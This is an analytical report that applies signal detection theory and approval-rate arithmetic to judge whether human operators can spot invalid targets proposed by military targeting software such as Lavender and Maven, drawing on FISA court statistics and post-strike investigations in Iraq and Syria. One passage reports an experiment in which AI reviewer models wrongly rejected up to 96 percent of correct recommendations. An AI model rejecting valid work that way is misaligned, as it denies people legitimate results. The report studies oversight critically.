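# Estimating how well operators detect invalid targets when combat provides no ground truth

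## What would it mean for an operator to detect invalid targets?

In military target review, a person approves or rejects a proposed target before an attack. Analysts used to build the proposals by hand, but software now generates many of them, and the usual reassurance is that a person still decides. The best-known examples of such software are Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and the US military's Maven Smart System. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said Maven has replaced as many as ten older data-analysis systems. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

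The value of that reassurance depends on whether the human can tell a bad proposal from a good one. Public debate tends to focus instead on how often the human says yes. Someone who approves nearly everything may be unable to spot the bad proposals, or may spot many of them and reject only the most blatant. In this report, a nomination is a person, building or object that a system proposes as a target for human approval, and the operator is the person who approves or rejects it.

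### From nomination to strike

The US procedure is a useful model because it is public and fairly detailed, though other armed forces' procedures differ. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the process begins when somebody identifies a potential target and staff open an electronic target folder for it. The folder is a set of linked web pages holding the intelligence, operational, planning and legal information on that person or object. Analysts add to it until the target meets the standard for being added to a list of candidates.

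Two checks can follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, which is optional, intelligence agencies judge whether the folder characterises the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw resources away from the riskiest cases. An agency's doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Every candidate goes through validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. After validation, the commander approves a prioritised list, planners assign forces and weapons, the strike takes place, and staff assess its effects. A faster, parallel process covers targets that turn up during current operations, usually within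 a 24-hour window.

So a commander may skip the check on whether the folder's description is right. A validation board can also question the description, and has reason to under the law of war, but its stated task is to decide whether the force may strike a target of that description.

Software acts at the start of this path, by proposing the target and perhaps by filling in part of the folder. The operator comes later and almost never sees the target directly, only a file with a name or a set of coordinates, some imagery, and perhaps an intercepted call or a score. In practice, several people may share the decision, and any of them may send a file back for more work. The simplest model ignores both complications and assumes one operator who either approves or rejects each target.

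### What makes a target invalid

A nominated target is invalid if, at the moment of decision, it was not a lawful military target of the kind claimed. An ordinary home is not usually a lawful target, but it can become one if fighters use it as a command post or a firing position. If the folder describes a command post and the building was only ever a home, the nomination was invalid. If fighters were using it as a command post and left an hour after the approval, the nomination was valid, and anything that went wrong afterwards is not part of the operator's judgement of the folder. Validity is also separate from proportionality, because a strike on a valid target can still be unlawful due to the civilian harm the attacker expects.

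The words "in fact" mean that a target's validity depends on what is really there, even if the file suggests otherwise. If a folder shows lorries unloading crates at night behind a shop, with an intercept that seems to mention rockets, but the crates hold tinned food, the target is invalid. The operator who approves it may be blameless, since the law generally judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Counting as errors only those approvals that a careful reader of the file would have refused is a fair way to judge an operator's conduct. However, it excludes every case in which the intelligence was wrong but looked right, so it gives a lower count of invalid targets and makes the review look better.

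A system may predict that someone belongs to an armed group, but membership doesn't always make a person liable to attack. An armed group that runs a territory also has clerks, cooks and medics. On a narrow legal view, only members whose continuing job is to fight may be attacked at any time. On a wider view, membership is enough for most of them, though medics keep their protection. Confirming that a man is on the group's payroll is therefore usually enough on the wider view, but on the narrow view a reviewer must still establish that his continuing job is to fight. An error rate for such a system means little until somebody specifies which view defines an error.

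### Separating ability from willingness

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for judgements of this kind. Psychologists first used it to study whether people could hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions, lie detection and factory inspection, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In target review, the signal is that a target is invalid, and the operator reports it by rejecting the target.

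Four outcomes are then possible. The table shows them for an imaginary operator B, who reviews 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are invalid.

| | Operator B rejects | Operator B approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid nomination | 41 (hits) | 59 (misses) | 100 |
| Valid nomination | 9 (false alarms) | 891 (correct approvals) | 900 |

Textbooks call the last outcome a "correct rejection" because the observer has rejected the idea that a signal is present. In targeting, the phrase would suggest that the operator rejected the target, when in fact the operator approved it.

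Two proportions fully describe operator B's performance in the table. The catch rate H is the share of invalid nominations that the operator rejects, here 41/100 = 0.41. The wrongful rejection rate F is the share of valid nominations that the operator rejects, here 9/900 = 0.01. Neither rate alone measures ability, because an operator can raise H simply by rejecting more nominations of both kinds, which also raises F.

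To pull ability and willingness apart, the theory supposes that each file leaves the operator with some degree of suspicion. Invalid targets arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some valid targets look odd and some invalid ones look fine. Drawn as a graph, each group forms a bell curve. The operator picks a level of suspicion, the criterion, and rejects whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is how far the operator's line sits from the point midway between them:

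d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve with that proportion of cases below it, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Half of all cases lie below the average, so z(0.50) = 0. About 16 percent lie more than one standard deviation below it, so z(0.16) is about −1. For operator B, z(0.41) ≈ −0.23 and z(0.01) ≈ −2.33, which gives d′ ≈ 2.10 and c ≈ 1.28.

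A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell valid targets from invalid ones, and operator B's d′ of 2.10 is well above that. Stanislaw and Todorov give a formula which implies that B, shown one valid and one invalid file side by side, would pick out the invalid one about 93 percent of the time. B's rejections are also mostly right, since 41 of the 50 fell on invalid targets. But B approved the other 59 invalid targets, which make up 6.2 percent of everything B approved, compared with 10 percent of what arrived.

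The criterion explains the gap. A c of zero would mean no leaning either way, and 1.28 is a strong leaning towards approval. If B moved to the neutral point with the same ability to tell invalid targets from valid ones, H would rise to about 0.85 and F to about 0.15. B would then catch 85 of the 100 invalid targets but turn down some 132 valid ones instead of 9. A commander might well reject that trade-off. In that case the 59 misses reflect a choice about how to treat doubt, and more training in reading files would be an odd first response.

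A file exactly at operator B's criterion is about 14.6 times as probable if the target is invalid as if it is valid (the natural logarithm of this ratio is c × d′, or 2.68). Because nine valid nominations arrive for every invalid one, the chance that the target is invalid is roughly 62 percent. B therefore approves some strikes on targets that, on the evidence in the file, are more likely invalid than valid.

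All of these figures depend on how an invalid target is defined. Suppose that 100 of the 900 "valid" people are members of the group with no fighting role, and that operator B, who checks only for membership, rejects one of them. Under the narrow legal view, those 100 people are invalid targets, so there are now 200 invalid nominations, of which B rejected 42, and 800 valid ones, of which B rejected 8. F stays at 0.01, but H falls to 0.21 and d′ to about 1.52, even though B's decisions have not changed.

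### Where the formulas can mislead

The sign convention for c varies. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, treats acceptance as the response, so a positive c there means a person tends to reject the advice. In this report, a high c always means a strong tendency to approve.

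The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed, with equal spread, for both valid and invalid targets. That is doubtful, because invalid targets arise from different errors, such as a mistaken identity, an old address or a mistranslated call, and the suspicion they arouse may well vary more than it does for valid ones. If so, d′ will change when the criterion shifts, even if the operator's ability to tell valid from invalid targets stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing for this problem requires graded answers, such as ratings of how sure the operator is. A log of approvals and rejections contains only yes-or-no decisions, so it can't reveal the problem.

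The model also assumes that the operator keeps the same criterion throughout. If the criterion shifts, pooled data can understate the operator's sensitivity. Suppose operator B stays at the neutral point for half the period and approves everything during the other half, an intense week. Pooling the two halves gives H ≈ 0.43 and F ≈ 0.07, and so a d′ of about 1.3, although B's sensitivity was 2.10 throughout.

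When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of invalid and of valid cases, before calculating the rates. This barely changes the result for operator B (d′ becomes 2.08), but it is misleading for an operator who approves all 1,000 nominations. The corrected rates are then 0.5/101 and 0.5/901, which give a d′ of about 0.7 only because there are fewer invalid cases than valid ones. Most researchers set d′ to zero when both rates are 0, but that is also a convention, because an operator who never rejects gives no evidence of whether they can tell invalid cases from valid ones.

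A recent experiment shows why both rates should be reported. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models reviewed another assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. As above, a flawed recommendation is the signal and "reject" is the response. The models caught at least 99 percent of the errors, whether or not they were also given an account of the assistant's checking. But as that account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 percent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 percent. Its catch rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The reviewers were language models that always had the disproving evidence in front of them, so the numbers do not carry over to officers reading target folders.

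### Two meanings of "rubber stamp"

People who call an operator a rubber stamp may mean that the operator's approvals have nothing to do with whether the target is valid. Suppose operator A never opens the folder and occasionally rejects a file to appear diligent. Apart from chance, A's catch rate equals A's wrongful rejection rate, so d′ is zero. A still prevents some wrongful strikes. Rejecting every tenth file unread would stop about 10 of the 100 invalid ones, along with 90 valid ones. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) ties "effective" oversight to a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. That aim is sensible, but a count of wrongful strikes averted would not by itself show that A had detected anything.

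People also use "rubber-stamping" for an operator who can tell valid from invalid targets at least to some extent but rejects only the most glaring cases, or who works under a procedure that doesn't require checking. Operator B is a mild example of the first. An operator with B's sensitivity but a still higher criterion for rejecting might catch 5 invalid targets in 100 and look much like A from outside. It seems best to reserve "rubber-stamping" for approval that does not depend on validity, and to describe an extreme criterion or a missing duty to check explicitly.

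The distinction affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies based on this finding would fail if their sensitivity had declined instead. Similarly, in targeting, an order to be stricter would help with operator B but would only make operator A reject more targets, valid and invalid alike.

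The written procedure also doesn't settle which kind of operator is at work. An operator with no duty to check may still notice that a photograph shows the wrong man, while one who checks every file conscientiously may have a d′ near zero if the file repeats the faulty intercept that misled the software and contains nothing else to go on. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the operator and the file, and a low d′ does not by itself show that the operator is lazy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists access to the relevant knowledge as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with self-control, fitting intentions and the causal power to change the result. Without that power, the overseer has only what the paper calls pseudo-options. An operator whose rejections the strike cell ignores could have a very high d′ and save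 nobody. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Orders, manuals and witnesses can establish that a procedure required no independent check. But establishing that an operator's approvals did not depend on whether the targets were valid requires H and F, and therefore some knowledge of which nominations were invalid, which combat rarely provides.

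## What can an approval rate show on its own?

An approval rate is often the only figure outsiders can get, because counting approvals doesn't require investigating the targets. Critics tend to read a rate near 100 percent as proof that nobody is checking, and defenders reply that the nominations were good. If the number of invalid nominations is known, arithmetic can narrow this dispute but not settle it.

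### One equation, three unknowns

An operator's rejections fall partly on invalid nominations and partly on valid ones. Let π, the invalid share, be the proportion of nominations reaching the operator that are invalid. The operator rejects a fraction H of those, which adds πH to the overall rejection rate. The other 1 − π are valid, and the operator rejects a fraction F of them, which adds (1 − π)F. If A is the approval rate, then

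1 − A = πH + (1 − π)F

For operator B, the example used above, this gives 0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.05, so B approves 95 percent.

A log of decisions supplies only the left-hand side. The three quantities on the right are all unknown, and very different values of them give the same total. Here are three operators who each approve 950 of 1,000 nominations:

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
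|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid share π | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Invalid nominations rejected | 5 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 41 of 50 |
| Valid nominations rejected | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 | 9 of 950 |
| Catch rate H | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Wrongful rejection rate F | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Invalid targets approved | 95 | 59 | 9 |

Operator A rejects files at random without reading them. Operator C is very good at spotting invalid targets and also receives better nominations. If C reviewed B's files, C would reject about 91 of every 1,000 and so have a lower approval rate than B.

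Operators B and C also rejected the same number of invalid files (41) and valid files (9). Even knowing the truth about every rejected file would not distinguish them, because they differ only in the 950 files that each approved.

### What a known invalid share adds

Suppose that π is known from elsewhere, for instance from an audit. There are still two unknowns, but F cannot be negative, so πH cannot be larger than the whole rejection rate. Therefore

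H ≤ (1 − A)/π

Suppose an operator approves 98 percent of nominations and 10 percent of nominations are invalid. Of 1,000 nominations, 100 are invalid and the operator rejects 20. Even if all 20 rejected targets were invalid, the operator still approved 80 invalid ones, so the catch rate is at most 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent. This limit doesn't rely on bell curves or any assumption about how the operator thinks.

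The upper limit on H falls as π rises, so a minimum value for π is enough to set one. If between 5 and 15 percent of targets are invalid, the limit at 98 percent approval is between 40 and 13 percent, and the safe claim is that H is at most 40 percent. If the rejection rate equals or exceeds π, there is no upper limit. Approval rates as high as 98 percent never set a lower limit on H, because every rejected target might have been valid. Approval data can therefore show that an operator caught few invalid targets, but not that the operator caught many.

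A low catch rate doesn't imply low sensitivity, though. Suppose the 20 rejections consist of 19 invalid targets and 1 valid one. H is then 0.19, F is about 0.001 and d′ is about 2.2, slightly higher than operator B's. This operator rejects rarely and only when sure, with a criterion c of about 1.97 against B's 1.28. Someone who picked the 20 files at random would have the same approval rate but a d′ of zero. In either case the review let through at least four-fifths of the invalid targets, which is a serious finding, but the approval rate doesn't show that the operator couldn't recognise them.

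The limit also holds only if A and π describe the same nominations under the same definition of an invalid target. Published error rates usually describe the software's output, which may differ from what the operator sees. This may be true of the figure of about 10 percent that press reports gave for Lavender. Suppose the software produces 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid, and analysts remove 50 of the invalid ones before the operator sees the rest. The operator's invalid share is then 50/950, or 5.3 percent, and at 98 percent approval the limit on the catch rate rises from 20 to 38 percent. If the analysts remove 90, the operator's invalid share falls below the 2 percent rejection rate and the limit disappears.

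### The operator who never overrides

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an operator with a 100% approval rate is not reviewing if the machine's measured error rate is above zero, whatever the official procedure may be.

The equation supports part of this. If A is 1, both terms on the right must be zero, so H is zero if any invalid nominations arrived. The operator caught none of them, regardless of how thorough the manual was or how long they spent at the screen.

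The further claim that an operator is not reviewing nominations requires a long enough record. Operators A, B and C each reject 5 percent of nominations, so each would approve 20 independent nominations in a row about 36 percent of the time, and 100 in a row less than 1 percent of the time. Because these odds are the same for all three, a short run of approvals does not help distinguish them. Even a long run may come from a careful operator whose files only repeat the machine's faulty evidence, or who has orders to reject only when nearly certain.

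Ghanem also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate, as one indicator alongside the catch rate on planted faults. A match between the two rates is weak evidence, because an operator who rejected every tenth file unread would match a 10 percent error rate exactly. If a commander set a minimum rejection rate, operator A could meet it without opening a file. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, similarly argues that a high correction rate is not necessarily good oversight, and would combine such rates with reviews of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the operator's agreements and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Checking agreements seems the better approach, since wrongly approved targets can only be among the approvals.

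The rule misleads most when review happens before anyone logs a decision. Suppose analysts show an operator 1,000 draft nominations, 100 of them invalid, and the operator questions 40 of the invalid ones by phone. The analysts withdraw 25 of those and correct the other 15, which named the wrong building. The remaining 975 go into the log, and the operator approves them all. The operator's catch rate is zero on the 60 invalid targets in the log, but 40 percent on the 100 in the drafts. Both figures are correct, but combining the log's approval rate with the drafts' invalid share would give a limit of zero on the catch rate, which is wrong for the drafts.

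### A court that approves almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, set up in 1978, rules on government requests to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists, and it normally hears only the government's side. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) reports that the judges denied eleven of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. Critics in Congress, the press and the law schools took this as a sign that the court was a rubber stamp.

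The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), answered in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the approval rate counted only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A court lawyer examines it, often telephones for more information, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, and staff pass it on to the government, which can then add facts, amend the request or drop it. Between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters submitted. Walton conceded that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

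The same letters can also be read less favorably. KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, pointed out that critics could accuse the court of working too closely with the government's lawyers, whom its staff might meet two or three times a week. Such frequent contact could mean that the court scrutinized applications closely, or that it helped the government write applications it would then approve.

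The court's approval rate for 2025 ranges from 61 to 100 percent, depending on which applications are included and what counts as approval. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, modifying eight. It also reported the courts' own count, which covers proposed applications and includes those solely for physical searches. Of those 257 proposals, the judges granted 157 (61 percent) without substantive modification, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. They therefore approved 99 percent at least in part.

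Even the 61 percent is hard to interpret. In its report on 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says it counts a draft as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. But it doesn't count changes the government makes to its own application, such as adding facts to support probable cause, so some requests recorded as simply granted may have needed correcting first. Conversely, a modification may only shorten the surveillance or add a reporting duty, which doesn't mean the government had picked the wrong person. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, quotes a former presiding judge, James Boasberg, who put the share of applications needing modification at about 20 percent. One of his examples was asking how the government knew that the suspect, and not the suspect's wife, would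 use a given computer. That question bears on whether the target is valid, but the published totals don't separate such cases from changes to the paperwork.

Clarke also rejects the critics' inference because government lawyers have little reason to submit a request they expect to lose. Applications take time and put the lawyers' reputations at risk, and the lawyers know the judges well. Even if the court would have refused every application that changed, 24.4 percent of the total, more than three-quarters would still have passed. Clarke adds that judges approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 ordinary wiretap requests in criminal cases, which are also heard with no opponent present. Clarke finds it a credible objection that those judges are rubber stamps too. The selection argument explains a high approval rate but doesn't show that the judges are rigorous, because lawyers facing a lax court would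 also win nearly every time, with weaker applications.

A machine can easily produce another nomination and isn't embarrassed when an operator rejects one, so Clarke's mechanism applies to targeting only if people screen the output before operators see it. Developers could produce a similar effect by tuning the software on past approvals. The software would then propose more of what operators tend to approve, but those targets would be valid more often only if the operators had already been distinguishing valid targets from invalid ones.

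Close questioning can also miss errors in the facts a court is given, and approval and modification rates cannot show this. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. After further checks, the government reported 209 errors in 27 of them, classed four as material, and concluded that none undermined the finding of probable cause. One application said that a suspect had expressed support for an organisation, but omitted evidence that the suspect had said so to provoke the police. The court relies on the government's assurance that the facts are accurate, so a judge could have read that application carefully and still missed the problem. The auditors chose the 29 by judgement, not at random, and all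 had been approved, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often the court catches flawed applications or wrongly rejects sound ones.

### When approvals rise with the workload

Suppose operator B's workload grows and B's approval rate climbs from 95 to 98 percent. B may have stopped paying attention, but the table gives three other sets of figures, per 1,000 nominations, that all produce 98 percent approval.

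| | Invalid nominations | Invalid rejected | Valid rejected | Invalid approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 41 | 9 | 59 | 2.1 |
| Stricter test for rejecting | 100 | 19 | 1 | 81 | 2.2 |
| Lower sensitivity | 100 | 11 | 9 | 89 | 1.1 |
| Better nominations | 25 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 2.1 |

With a stricter test for rejecting, B reads as well as before but now rejects only the most suspicious files, perhaps because rejections hold up the queue. The slight rise in d′ comes only from rounding to whole numbers. With lower sensitivity, B skips the pages where signs of error tend to appear, so fewer invalid files look suspicious, while valid files look much as they did. B still rejects 1 percent of valid files, but c rises here too, from 1.28 to about 1.78, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, which has moved. With better nominations, B's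 performance hardly changes, but far fewer invalid targets get through per 1,000. If the volume also quadrupled, about 60 invalid targets would get through in total, much the same as before.

Each explanation has a plausible mechanism. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case review turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high, and says overriding should not harm an operator's career where managers measure throughput. Such harm would mainly shift the operator's criterion for rejecting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight needs, which would lower sensitivity. Ghanem expects approving every action at high volume to make operators complacent and reduce the catch rate, but a lower catch rate could come from either a stricter test for rejecting or a loss of sensitivity. Nominations might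 improve because developers fixed a known fault or because a commander added analysts upstream.

The approval rate can also stay steady while an operator's detection gets worse. Suppose a commander wants more targets, so the software's threshold is lowered, and 200 nominations in every 1,000 are now invalid instead of 100. If operator B rejects 42 of the invalid nominations and 8 of the 800 valid ones, the approval rate is still 95 percent. But B's catch rate has fallen from 41 percent to 21 percent, and 158 invalid targets get through per 1,000 nominations instead of 59.

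## What does post-strike assessment say about whether a target was valid?

Armed forces review their strikes afterwards. The US military does this in two ways, but neither is designed to supply the missing ground truth about whether the nomination was valid. In battle damage assessment, analysts work out what the weapon did to the target. In civilian-casualty assessment, officers decide whether a strike probably killed or injured civilians, and in doing so they sometimes also establish whether the nomination was valid.

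### Battle damage assessment

Under US joint doctrine, analysts first assess physical damage, which is what blast, fragments and fire did to the building or vehicle. They judge this mainly from the aircraft's video and later imagery. They then estimate functional damage, which is how much of its ability to function the target has lost and how long the enemy would need to repair or replace it. Finally, they assess the effect on the target system, the wider network the target belongs to, such as an air-defence system or a fuel supply chain. The results help a commander decide whether to strike again.

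At every stage, analysts take the target's description from the folder. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Department of Defense, 2018) defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. Functional damage is the loss of the function listed in the folder. Suppose an ordinary home is listed as a command post and a bomb flattens it. Analysts would record total physical damage and total functional damage, because the building can no longer serve as a command post. At the last stage, they might doubt the description if enemy units went on coordinating exactly as before, but they could just as well conclude that the enemy had a spare command post.

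In September 2015, the US-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State (ISIS), the armed group that then held much of northern Iraq and Syria. The coalition posted a video of two compounds in Mosul disappearing in smoke, with a caption that called them a car-bomb factory. Khan and Gopal (2017) reported in *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine article, that the buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and that the strike killed four members of the family. The video was still an accurate record of the physical damage.

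The visible effects of a strike can sometimes help analysts identify the target. A bomb that hits a weapons store often sets off a secondary explosion, and the lack of one is a reason for doubt. But analysts can misread these signs. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, describes a November 2016 attack on a compound north of Raqqa, Syria, that a task force believed to be an explosives factory. After hitting a truck that had left the compound, the operators thought they saw secondary explosions, and they got approval to bomb three buildings partly on that evidence. A later review found that the "explosions" were reflections from a nearby building and that the compound was probably a cotton gin. When the target is a person whom software has marked as a member of an armed group, the effects of the weapon provide no evidence of membership.

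### Civilian-casualty assessment

A casualty assessment starts with an allegation. Sometimes the military raises it, for instance when a pilot sees a car enter the frame just before impact. More often, according to Khan, it comes from a news outlet, social media or a non-governmental organisation. An officer uses a checklist to decide whether the case merits further inquiry, and most cases never reach a video review. In those that do, staff look at footage, strike logs and chat messages between aircrew and controllers. They call the allegation credible if they judge it "more likely than not" that the strike caused civilian casualties, and noncredible otherwise.

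"Noncredible" covers far more than false allegations. In the files that Khan obtained, officers closed about a quarter of the noncredible cases because the allegation lacked details such as a specific location or a 48-hour time frame. They rejected more than half because they found no matching strike in the logs, or too many possible matches. CJTF-OIR (2022), the coalition's military headquarters, likewise listed 105 reports as non-credible, saying it had "insufficient information" at that time to conclude that a coalition strike had probably caused the casualties.

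Much of the evidence comes from the same cameras that guided the strike. Khan studied 1,311 assessments and found only one in which investigators had visited the site and two in which they had interviewed witnesses or survivors. In January 2017, the coalition bombed what it took to be a headquarters for foreign ISIS fighters in East Mosul. Officers rejected an allegation of civilian deaths because the pre-strike assessment had found no civilians in the building and 82 seconds of footage taken afterwards showed none. The bombs had actually hit three family homes and killed 16 civilians, and three ISIS buildings down the street were untouched. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of enquiries from the New York Times. Ground truth has to be independent of the decision under study, but these officers used the original decision as evidence that it had been correct.

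A more thorough investigation would still miss many invalid targets, because investigations begin with reported harm to civilians. Suppose software nominates a furniture warehouse as a rocket store, and a strike destroys it at night, when it is empty. Nobody dies and perhaps nobody complains, so the records list one rocket store destroyed. A mistake can also go unrecorded when a strike kills a man who is alone and the military counts him as a fighter, unless somebody takes up his case. The Intercept (2021) reported one such case from Yemen. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not acknowledge that a man killed in January 2019 was a civilian until about five months after the human rights group Mwatana presented evidence that he was a noncombatant.

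The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, a later instruction that took effect in December 2023, partly closed this gap on paper. According to NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties*, assessors are now supposed to consider damage to civilian objects as well as casualties. That would cover the empty warehouse. But someone would still have to suspect that it was a civilian building, and few people have a reason to look into a strike that killed nobody.

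Casualty assessments expose some invalid targets. Airwars, a London non-profit that tracks reports of civilian harm, describes a declassified assessment of a strike in Raqqa in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians. The coalition had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. The review of the cotton gin also exposed an invalid target, but the task force still defended the attack as legitimate, citing a news report that ISIS controlled three-quarters of Syrian cotton production. The nomination was invalid under the definition used here because the compound was not an explosives factory, but anyone who accepted the substitute justification would count it as valid.

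### Checking the official record on the ground

Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. Of these, 103 form a systematic sample of every airstrike they could identify from the period of ISIS rule in the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and in Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of East Mosul. They searched street by street rather than starting from complaints, so the sample includes strikes that nobody had reported.

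At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched the debris for bomb fragments and traces of ISIS, and compared satellite images from before and after. They left out damage from ground combat and demolitions. They mapped the houses and facilities ISIS had used, with the help of more than 100 sets of coordinates from informants. They also checked every alleged death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

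About one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own data listed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was 31 times as high. Because the Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, US Air Force analysts compared the 103 sites with the coalition's strike log and accepted a site as a probable coalition strike only if the log had an entry within 50 metres. Khan and Gopal also calculated the rate using a looser limit of 600 metres.

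| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |
| Whole sample, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about one in five | 75 |

The figure of 31 is somewhat uncertain because it rests on six strikes out of 30, and even a properly random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 37 percent. The three areas were also built-up, whereas the coalition's total presumably includes many strikes on open country, where fewer civilians live. Other choices probably lowered the estimate. The sample omits West Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians. It also omits every strike after a rule change in December 2016 that let more commanders call in aircraft. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted*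 (2017), an interview with both reporters, Gopal added that the coalition had unusually good informants in the region. Even a rate of 10 percent would be about 15 times the official one. Khan said in the same interview that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, a finding that holds whether or not the three areas were typical.

The comparison also exposed faults in the log. The strike logged nearest to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. An officer who checked a complaint about the plant against that log would have had grounds to close the case.

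The apparent reason for each deadly strike bears most directly on validity. In about a third of them, an ISIS target nearby seemed to explain the deaths. In about half, Khan and Gopal found no discernible ISIS target nearby. Those strikes make up roughly one in ten of the whole sample, but this figure does not measure the invalid share. The reporters did not have the target folders, and a fighter who had slept in a house for a week might have left no trace. The figure also leaves out any strike that hit an invalid target and killed no civilians.

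In one case, an informant saw an ISIS mortar under some trees near Qaiyara's rail yard and passed on the coordinates. The mortar was gone by the time the coalition decided to act, and the strikes killed five members of a family living nearby. The nomination was invalid when the coalition made its decision, even though the tip was good when the informant sent it.

Khan's 2021 study used the military's own casualty assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Officers had judged 216 of the 1,311 credible, about one in six. Reporters then visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

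According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification of civilians as fighters played a part in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. These percentages describe different sets of cases, and the visited sites included allegations that the military had rejected, so multiplying official figures by four would not correct them. It is unsurprising that the official figure is lower, because an officer who reviews the same video that made a farmer look like a fighter will often make the same mistake. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague had predicted such an undercount because so few American troops were on the ground. Their prediction appeared in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

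Khan also found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. The planned strikes had more vetting, which is some evidence that more review does little good when the reviewers have the same faulty intelligence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because planners may have had longer to work on the targets that were harder to identify.

Official records can also err in the other direction. The Intercept (2021) found that in one annual report the Pentagon wrongly accepted responsibility for 50 deaths in 11 airstrikes, most of which allied countries had carried out.

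Military officials have conceded that mistakes happen but disputed their scale. In 2017 Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, wrote that reports of civilian casualties were vastly inflated and that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. In 2021 Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told the New York Times that investigators may be unable to visit sites in hostile territory, that ISIS fighters hid among civilians, and that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. He also accepted that "confirmation bias is a real concern". Limited access is a fair explanation for missing ground truth, but it does not make aerial video a substitute. Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded Central Command's air forces, had told Khan and Gopal in 2017 that getting at the truth would take both the view from altitude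 and people on the ground. Three weeks after publication, the two reporters told Airwars that the coalition had neither confirmed nor denied the particular deaths they had documented.

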